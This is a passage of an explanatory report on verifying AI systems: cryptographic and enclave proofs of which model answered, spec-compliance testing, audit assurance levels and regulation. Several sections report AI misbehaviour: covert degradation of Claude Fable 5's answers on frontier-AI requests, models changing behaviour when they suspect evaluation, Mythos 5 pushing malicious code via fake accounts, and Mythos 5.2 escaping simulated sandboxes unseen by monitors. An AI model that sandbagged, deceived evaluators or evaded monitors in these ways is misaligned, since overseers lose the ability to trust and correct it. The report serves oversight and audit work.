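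To make speeds easier to compare across model sizes, the table divides the seconds needed to prove 1,000 tokens by the number of parameters, in billions, that the model uses per token. It includes zkLLM, a system from 2024, as a baseline. The Attestable figure is based on the company's reported speed of 53 tokens a second and assumes that its 31-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token.

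| System | Parameters used per token | Longest text | Seconds per billion parameters | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens in the test | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | 16.2 billion | 1,024 tokens | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 0.48–0.75 | No |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 16,000 tokens | about 0.6 | Yes |

By this measure, the three newer systems are similar in speed, and all are roughly 40 to 60 times faster than zkLLM. Some of that improvement comes from newer chips, and the systems don't prove exactly the same thing.

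Other designs reduce the computation needed by checking only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* applies this approach to Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model than Maverick.

Song's FlashProve-Next also checks random parts, but keeps them secret. It lets the provider serve its normal floating-point model, which would avoid FlashProve's mismatch between the proven model and the served one. It records intermediate numbers during serving and later proves that the chosen parts are correct to within a small rounding margin. In about 3.8 million checks on honest calculations from five models, this margin caused no false rejections.

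The saving weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computing in every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering these limits to 10% would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and proofs would take about 6.6 times as much computing. The prototype is also at an early stage. It needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, even with a less demanding setting of 153 samples.

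### Enclaves for every answer

Secure enclaves add much less overhead than any of these proofs. In the benchmarks of Nvidia's chips, confidential mode reduced speed by about 1% to 40%, compared with a 72-fold overhead for FlashProve. To tie answers to a model, the enclave would hash the weights as it loaded them, include that hash in its attestation report and sign every answer with a key that never leaves the enclave. The customer could then check a short signature instead of an 18.78-megabyte proof, and the provider could keep using floating-point arithmetic and random sampling.

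Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related technology that the company studied with the security firm Pattern Labs. It encrypts users' data so that only servers verified as trustworthy, through a process called attestation, can read it. The technology is meant to protect data and model weights, so it doesn't by itself show customers which model answered. The same kind of attestation could show this if the attestation report included a hash of the weights and customers could verify the report.

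The customer would still have to trust the chip makers, and whoever controls the building might be able to steal a signing key. Song also points out that Nvidia's confidential-computing features don't help a provider that runs its models on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A provider could use both methods, with an enclave signing every answer and a zero-knowledge proof checking one in 1,000. Someone who stole the enclave's key could sign answers from a cheaper model, but would risk exposure whenever the verifier chose one of them for proof. With FlashProve, this would work properly only if the enclave ran the integer version of the model. Otherwise many honest answers would fail the proof check, and a provider caught cheating could blame the failure on differences in arithmetic.

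## Does the deployed system behave as its published specification says?

Proof that the tested weights produced an answer doesn't show whether the answer follows the developer's rules. A developer could promise that its model won't flatter users, and then prove that the tested weights produced every reply, even if those replies are flattering. Checking that the system behaves as promised therefore requires different evidence from checking that the declared system is running.

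Developers usually make promises about a model's behaviour in a model specification, a published statement of how they want it to behave. OpenAI publishes a detailed Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. A model can violate its specification without anyone intending it. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *SpecEval* that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback.

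### From a clause to a score

A specification consists of ordinary sentences, so somebody has to turn each one into test questions before a model can pass or fail it. OpenAI wants its models to be "rationally optimistic", for example. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that turns a clause like this into a score in four steps:

1. An AI model, the test maker, thinks of situations where the clause matters. In one, a student has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
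2. The test maker writes messages that the student might send and tries them on a model. A second AI model, the judge, rates the results from 1 to 5, and the test maker uses the ratings to write better messages in the next round.
3. The researchers keep 20 messages for each clause, with a spread of ratings, and check a small random sample by hand.
4. The model under test answers all 20. The judge reads each answer alongside the clause and some examples of good and bad answers, and decides whether it complies.

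GPT-4.1 failed the student's question because it made unrealistic guarantees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement and passed.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers on 118 clauses taken from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, each company's own model judged whether that company's models followed its rules. Anthropic's models scored 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Because the judge is the company's own model, a low score is hard to attribute to bias against the company. A high score is less informative, because a model may miss the same faults when judging as it did when answering. However, averaging the verdicts of three companies' models gave similar results.

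These scores don't measure how often ordinary users will see a violation, because the researchers chose some questions that were likely to produce one. The ranking is also doubtful. While the system was writing the questions, GPT-4.1 served as test maker, judge and test subject, so the questions may be unusually good at exposing its faults. Google's rules were DeepMind's 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot.

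A low score can also mean that the clause is badly worded. OpenAI wants its models to admit their lack of expertise, suggest safety precautions and give only generic advice in dangerous situations. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could have saved someone's life. Clauses about form are easier to test. OpenAI wants most refusals to be one sentence long and never preachy. The GPT models generally managed this, but Claude, whose refusals were longer, did not.

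### When good principles collide

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the specifications themselves. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had AI models write requests that brought the two values into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The model must either risk misleading the board or add caveats against the user's instructions.

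Zhang and colleagues produced over 300,000 such scenarios and compared the answers of 12 models. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, using three samples of 1,000 scenarios each. The table counts an answer as a failure if at least two of the three AI judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
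| Random scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all fail to meet the specification, there may be no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found clauses that contradicted each other or could mean several things.

The failure rates depend heavily on the judges, any two of whom agreed only about 70% of the time. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. If a law required models to comply with their specifications without saying who judges compliance and how, the measured failure rate could vary fivefold.

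### Do the judges agree with people?

The AI judges' agreement with people varies a lot from one set of rules to another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, had six people check 90 answers, two to each answer. The AI judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, those rates are 0.71 and 0.76.

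*PROBE* (2026) reports a much worse result with four policies for AI agents that use tools. Two people checked 208 cases and disagreed on only one, so the policies weren't especially vague. But the AI judge reported violations in 159 (77%) of the 207 cases they agreed on, and its agreement with them was close to chance. An auditor therefore has to check the judge against people again for each new set of rules.

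Even a good judge can greatly overstate the violation rate when violations are rare. Suppose 2% of answers break a rule, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of violations and 90% of compliant answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 compliant answers. The reported rate is 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. Having people reread the 116 flagged answers would correct most of the error with far less work than reading all 1,000.

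### Claude Fable 5

Even careful testing covers only the system that produced the answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. A hash of the weights therefore can't distinguish them.

The safeguards rely on classifiers, separate programs that look for requests on certain topics. If a request concerned dangerous biology or hacking, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it and the user would see a notice. The 319-page card said that requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems used for large training runs, would be treated differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".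 Anthropic has since replaced this wording, but Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, copied the original.

Anthropic named three ways of weakening the answers. It could change the prompt before the model received it, add steering vectors (numbers that push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction) to the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model by training a small set of weights, as LoRA does. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It argued that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and said it didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards.

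Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several, including some who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the policy would increase its power over everyone else without stopping the frontier from advancing.

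Anthropic backed down by the following day, and a spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly and with few false alarms. The company warned that users might now see more false alarms.

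Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In its apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests about frontier AI development, and the user sees which model replied. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let another model answer.

The original policy conflicted with Anthropic's own constitution. As Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out, Claude is supposed to help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". The system around the model broke this rule, though the model itself may have followed it.

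Outsiders would probably not have discovered the safeguard by testing. If it affects 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests has only a 26% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 10,000. The tester would then have to notice that an answer was slightly worse than it should have been. The public found out because Anthropic published the policy, and a company that wanted to deceive people would not have published it.

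### Which model did the testers measure?

Visible fallbacks caused a different problem for outside testers, because Opus 4.8 was answering some of the questions they gave Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how two testers handled this. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and published scores that combined both models' answers. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second if Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th if refusals counted as failures.

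Some testers had to search logs to find out which model had answered, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, put the notice of a switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards interrupted about 35% of the tasks, some halfway through. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

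Anthropic's alignment assessment mostly tested Mythos 5 without the public product's safeguards. In a smaller test with the safeguards on, an AI investigator tried about 440 times to get Fable 5 to help with misuse. Opus 4.8 took over in more than half of the conversations. Fable 5 did well in this test, but partly because of the classifiers and Opus.

Outsiders can't repeat some of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Those results depend on internal testing software, very large computing budgets, or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at other frontier companies and said that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google in some respects.

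### Specifications for whole systems

Forethought, a research organisation, wants developers to make promises about the whole system that users interact with. A company could declare that its model specification applies to everything it deploys, or write a separate "system spec". Either would cover the hidden instructions, the classifiers and the rules for routing requests between models.

Forethought also proposes that companies pledge not to secretly alter answers to selected requests. They would have to prominently announce any safeguard that alters answers in this way, rather than mention it in an obscure part of a system card. If a company broke the pledge, employees would have good grounds to blow the whistle. Forethought concedes that such pledges are rather weak protection and hopes that outside verification will follow.

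Much of a system spec could be verified with methods that already exist for weights:

| Part of the system | What the operator could commit to | What an outsider still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A hash of the weights and of every steering vector or added set of weights | Whether the model behaves well |
| Hidden instructions | A hash of each version of the text | Whether the text is harmless, unless an auditor reads it |
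| Classifiers | A hash of each classifier and its threshold for flagging a request | Whether it flags the right requests |
| Routing | A hash of the rules, and a signed label on each answer naming the model | Whether the rules single anyone out, unless an auditor reads them |

The commitment has to cover all the parts together. If a proof covered only Fable 5's weights, Anthropic could still have changed the prompts without making the proof fail, because the same weights would have processed the altered text. Steering vectors or added weights change the computation, so they would have made the proof fail unless Anthropic had included them in its commitment.

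A secure enclave could attest to the complete program. The program would have to reject any instructions, rules or weights that weren't in the commitment, because the operator could otherwise supply new ones after attestation. It would also need to do the routing itself, or the operator could divert a request before it reached the enclave.

Operators will want to adjust their classifiers often, and The Batch notes that Anthropic can do so at any time. Operators could publish a new hash with each change. Outside testers wouldn't learn what had changed, but they would know that their old scores might no longer apply.

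### What operators may keep secret

Anthropic's concern about probing is reasonable, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon could use the text of a classifier's rules, or its exact threshold, to find a wording that gets through. Operators can fairly keep these details from the public, as long as an auditor can examine them confidentially and confirm that they match the published hashes.

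Developers have a much weaker case for hiding that they have deliberately made a particular answer worse. A researcher who gets deliberately bad advice may abandon a good idea or build on faulty code. Anthropic was already showing notices for biology and hacking, where misuse could do great harm, so it evidently thought it could protect those areas without deceiving users.

Willison wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of research altogether. Verification could show users which restrictions apply to them, but it can't settle whether Anthropic should impose them.

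### Rare triggers and selected users

An auditor who tests a system from an ordinary account learns only how the system treats that account. The effects of Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been concentrated in fewer than one organisation in 1,000, so an auditor who recruited 100 organisations at random would have had less than a 10% chance of including one of those affected.

Forethought worries about much narrower targeting, aimed at a political party, a demographic group or even one person. Such targeting doesn't require retraining, so a company could introduce and remove it quickly. Governments might also press companies to use it, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

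The auditor can send the same questions from accounts that differ in only one respect, such as the user's country, and compare the answers. This tests only the differences the auditor thinks of. Reading the routing rules would reveal a list of names, but a classifier could recognise a group by its dialect or usual topics without one. White-box searches may find a hidden trigger in the model's weights, but not one in the surrounding software.

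### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

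The 96% figure may not apply to other tests. In June, AISI had found that the earlier Mythos 5 very rarely voiced such suspicions unprompted in tests that used new methods to make the scenarios more realistic. A model can also suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act differently when they suspect a test, by examining their internal activity during behavioural audits. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and in 32–36% of those from three other recent models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to discount the audits' results.

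Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so it breaches the specification if its choices change when it suspects a test. Ordinary tests can't easily check for this, because the auditor would need to observe the model when it doesn't suspect one. Researchers with white-box access can suppress the internal signs of suspicion and see how the model's behaviour changes, as Anthropic tried with Mythos 5.

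Good behaviour in tests can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers tested them in similar situations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models suspected they were being tested.

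Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence in its favour.

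Monitoring a model in use avoids some of these problems, but it is becoming less reliable too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, that some of the decline has been faster than they expected. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also suspect that it is being tested, or plan to break a rule, without leaving a written trace.

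AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

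An auditor could instead grade answers from a committed log of real users' conversations, which contain no unusual test questions for the model to recognise. The AI judge could run inside an enclave so that nobody has to read private conversations. This would work well for estimating how often the system breaks rules that apply to many conversations, but it can't show how the system would behave in situations no user has yet raised.

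## How ready are these mechanisms for use?

Before using one of these mechanisms, a regulator needs to know which of roughly five stages of development it has reached. The first is an idea, a published design that nobody has built. The second is a laboratory prototype, which runs only on public models or stand-in data. The third is a pilot, which involves real secrets or live products. The fourth is routine use, when people who had no part in inventing the mechanism rely on it repeatedly. The fifth is resistance to a determined cheat, when skilled attackers with time, money and access to the hardware have tried to defeat the mechanism and failed.

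A mechanism can be in routine use and still fail at the last stage. Cloud customers already rent Nvidia's enclaves, for example, but researchers with physical access to a server have defeated the enclaves' attestation.

| Mechanism | Stage | Largest demonstration | Cost | Whom one must trust | Main missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests and reruns of training | Laboratory prototype | Models of up to 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of the training compute, plus reruns | A verifier who sees the data and weights | A way to find small secret additions |
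| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Laboratory prototype | Full training steps for 10 million parameters, fine-tuning steps for 13 billion | About 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step | The mathematics and the verifier's software | Proofs of floating-point training at scale |
| Training run or checked in an enclave | Laboratory prototype | Fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model | Up to 36% more time, plus storage | Chip makers and whoever controls the building | Attested training across many machines |
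| Network taps and reruns in a data centre | Idea, with a first pilot under construction | One rack, no results yet | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost | Simple devices that both sides can inspect | A complete system that has survived attacks |
| Guarantee processor beside each AI chip | Idea | An early device that measures power | Unknown | Makers of the processor and its enclosure | A tested, tamper-proof enclosure |
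| Secret tests in an enclave | Pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 | About 1–40% of the chip's speed, plus legal work and code review | Chip makers and, in the pilot, Google | Models spread over several machines |
| Deep access for human auditors | Pilot, repeated several times | METR's reviews of unpublished Anthropic evidence | Perhaps $1 million or more for an audit lasting months | The auditor, and the company's choice of evidence | Access on the auditor's terms |
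| Statistical comparison of answers | Pilot on live services | Three unofficial resellers | Hundreds to tens of thousands of queries | Whoever supplies the reference answers | A trusted copy of a closed model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Laboratory prototype | A 400-billion-parameter open model | At least 72 times ordinary running, or about 7% extra if one request in 1,000 gets a proof | The mathematics and the verifier's software | Long texts and floating-point models |
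| Enclave signature on every answer | Idea, using parts already on sale | Speed tests of enclaves with models of up to 397 billion parameters | About 1–40% of the chip's speed | Chip makers and whoever controls the building | A major provider that offers it |
| Tests against a published specification | Pilot on live services | 16 models and 118 clauses | AI judges, plus people to check them | The judge and the operator | Proof that users get the tested system |

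The size of a demonstration can be a misleading measure of how ready a mechanism is. FlashProve handled the largest model, with 400 billion parameters, but the weights were already public, so a leak would have harmed nobody. The Gemini pilot used a small model but is closer to practical use, because Google and the testers both put real secrets at risk.

### Four levels of assurance

A real audit combines several of these mechanisms with interviews and documents. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade whole audits, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their very uncertain estimates, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026. For the last two dates, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

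| Level | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of testing found no glaring problem in one system | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
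| AAL-3, high | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Collusion, or compromised chips and monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming that it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a company says it released a model only after the model had passed its tests for hacking ability. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests through an interface and mostly relies on the company's account of how it decided to release the model. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the records of the decision, interviews staff and checks that customers are getting the model it examined. It still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

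An AAL-3 auditor has white-box access to every model, watches major decisions as they happen and can look into anything. An AAL-4 auditor also assumes that the company is lying. At that level, several teams that share no tools or suppliers make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to staff who report hidden computing.

Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible. AAL-3 relies on an account of all the company's computing, backed by cryptographic records such as proofs of training. Nobody can yet produce such records for a frontier model. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation that remains reliable even if the owner tampers with the machines.

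The organisational demands are also severe. An AAL-3 auditor must stay for years and be paid by someone other than the company, and another body must read its unredacted reports and inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably also need governments to take part, since some of the evidence could be secret for national security reasons.

Results since January have brought AAL-2 closer. Brundage and colleagues said it needed better ways to protect intellectual property, and the Gemini pilot demonstrated one. METR's recent work for Anthropic also has some features of an AAL-2 audit, such as access to unpublished evidence. But METR's October review relied on Anthropic's own report, whereas an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to rely mainly on direct evidence.

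The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, still look out of reach. The most detailed plan for proving claims about frontier training puts the first deployable version around mid-2029 and leaves out reinforcement learning. There are no reported results yet on how often the first pilots of data-centre monitoring catch hidden training runs. A full AAL-3 audit by early 2027 is therefore unrealistic. AAL-4 by late 2027 looks even less likely, because chip makers still exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to withstand. However, a company could provide much of what AAL-3 requires now, without new technology, by opening its models, records and meetings to an auditor.

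### Two feasibility taxonomies

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, has rated 40 mechanisms in two papers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, covers 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and data centres. *Beyond Training*, also from 2026, covers 20 more mechanisms for models in use. Both papers grade each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative.

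The two papers define their grades differently, although the second describes its scale as identical to the first. The April paper counted a mechanism as deployable if a functional prototype or production system existed. The September paper counted it as deployable if a major provider was already selling the underlying technology, even if that technology gave a regulator little assurance. The third grade changed from meaning that no working prototype existed to meaning that key components are missing and the mechanism is five to ten years away.

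The later definition helps to explain why 15 of the 20 mechanisms for models in use count as deployable. One of them is reporting the results of safety tests. Cloud companies offer tools for this, but none of the four Ansari examined signs the results cryptographically, so a customer has to trust whoever wrote the report. Another is reading a model's written reasoning. Ansari treats whether that reasoning is faithful as a separate question from whether the mechanism is feasible. A regulator can't separate the two questions so easily, now that AISI has found models solving harder problems without writing anything down.

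The ratings also depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings in the later paper, agreed with five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

Most of the hardware mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable are familiar, such as cloud billing records, electricity meters, export controls and site inspections. Even mechanisms with this rating may depend on the cooperation of those being checked. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic was 95% accurate across ten types of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on disguised workloads. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and attesting to its workload in an enclave still require research.

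Ansari's ratings differ from the views of the people building the technology in three places:

- **Enclaves.** The April paper repeats an older statement that GPU enclaves can't yet span several GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support up to eight. Ansari is still right that enclaves aren't ready for training runs on thousands of chips. By September Ansari rated enclaves for inference as near-term, and blamed the delay on providers' product decisions, not on missing technology.
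- **Zero-knowledge proofs of answers.** In September Ansari put these in the five-to-ten-year grade, because the computing they needed was orders of magnitude beyond what was commercially viable. Anthropic announced FlashProve less than eight weeks later. Its 72-fold overhead is still far too high for proving every answer, so Ansari's rating stands for that use. It looks too pessimistic for a provider that proves one request in 1,000.
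- **Guarantee processors.** Petrie and Aarne hoped to have these ready by 2027. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide adoption, which would mean roughly 2032 to 2034. Petrie and Aarne's own calculation of how slowly new chips displace old ones fits Ansari's dates better than their target.

### Good enough for an audit, too weak for a treaty

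Ansari's later paper also assesses each mechanism against attackers with low, medium and high resources in four roles: the model's developer, the operator who runs it, a user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that operates the model itself, and only three offer partial protection: enclave attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on the number of requests.

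Most of the other mechanisms fail because they rely on a cloud company to meter requests, keep logs and apply filters, and a state can run the model on its own machines without doing any of this.

Cloud records suit a national regulator, which can order a company to hand them over, but they are of little use in a treaty. Verifying a treaty requires on-chip counters, proofs of training and guarantee processors, which are among the least developed mechanisms in the hardware paper.

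The same enclave can be adequate for auditing a company but inadequate for verifying a treaty. Suppose it costs $1 million to extract a chip's signing key. A company taking a voluntary safety test would have little reason to pay that, since it would gain little from a forged score and could lose its customers if anyone found out. A state that wanted to hide a military model worth $10 billion to it would pay. National auditors can also rely on courts, which can order a search of a company's offices or question its staff under oath, whereas a treaty inspector sees only what the inspected state allows.

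Ansari, like Petrie and Aarne, thinks it may be enough for a treaty if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find. The greater danger is a back door added during design or manufacture, because every chip would contain it. Taking sample chips apart, as in an AAL-4 audit, would expose the back door to inspectors, but they might not recognise it.

There may be little time to develop better mechanisms. New security features are easiest to impose while a handful of companies make all the advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036, around the time the slower mechanisms would come into wide use.

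### What holds back adoption

Money is a fairly small obstacle, at least for the lower audit levels. An AAL-1 audit would require at most 0.6% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Legal agreements and code review are a bigger problem, as Trask and colleagues found with double-blind tests. Standard contracts and reusable test programs would help.

Auditors with the right skills are also scarce, because the work combines two professions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while traditional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for auditors, a body to audit them, and legal protection for those who test in good faith.

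Desai's main complaint is that when the White House and six AI companies agreed in September 2026 on a need for independent assessments, they didn't define who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable result. Desai is right about this gap, but also runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

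Badly drafted rules can waste an audit even if the auditor is honest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The hardest obstacle is that almost no one requires developers to prove their claims. Ansari found that the compute rules in the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. A developer that builds a proof system therefore takes on an expense and a risk of public failure that competitors avoid by offering only a promise. Regulators also have good reason to hesitate, because they could not enforce a law that requires an unfinished technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting with government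 purchasing, where an agency could refuse to buy a model for health care or defence unless an outsider had audited its developer.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Illinois has the strongest requirement among the recent American measures. Its SB 315 is described in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that contributed to the bill's wording. According to the group, the bill makes frontier developers commission an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report before they release a new model. These requirements combine human audits with disclosure, and the group mentions no duty to supply cryptographic or hardware evidence.

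California and Virginia are still setting up the profession that would do such audits. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans anyone who isn't on it from selling AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. As the group describes them, the three laws regulate auditors or prepare to, and don't require developers to prove anything.

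At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord therefore calls for a human audit but creates no legal duty to have one. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

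The government also tests some models itself, through arrangements that rely on human testers rather than technical proof. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. They may supply versions with weakened safeguards, which show more clearly what a model can do. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Officials finished a framework for these voluntary reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that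 the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish it.

Congress may go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections, but it is a discussion draft from June and doesn't yet require anyone to prove, audit or disclose anything.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about eight times as many as the 100-billion-parameter example used earlier. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Ansari, these duties rely on self-assessment and disclosure and require no technical proof of how much computing was used. The threshold also creates no duties for inference, so it gives a provider no reason to prove which model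 answered a request.

Technical proof wouldn't close every gap in a rule like this. A developer could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below it. A proof of how much computing the smaller model's training used would be valid but would leave out most of the computing behind its abilities.

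## Does funding verification shift power toward overseers?

People who fund verification often hope that it will restrain whoever controls advanced AI: the companies that train the models, the operators that run them and the governments that use them. An overseer is a party that checks these controllers and can act on what it finds, such as a regulator, a court, a legislature or a rival state. The argument that paying for verification moves power from controllers to overseers needs five premises:

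1. Outsiders can't now check the claims that matter most to abuses of power.
2. More money would make those checks possible, or cheaper.
3. Controllers will have to submit to the checks.
4. Whoever receives the results has different interests from the controller and can act on them.
5. The same tools don't strengthen controllers just as much.

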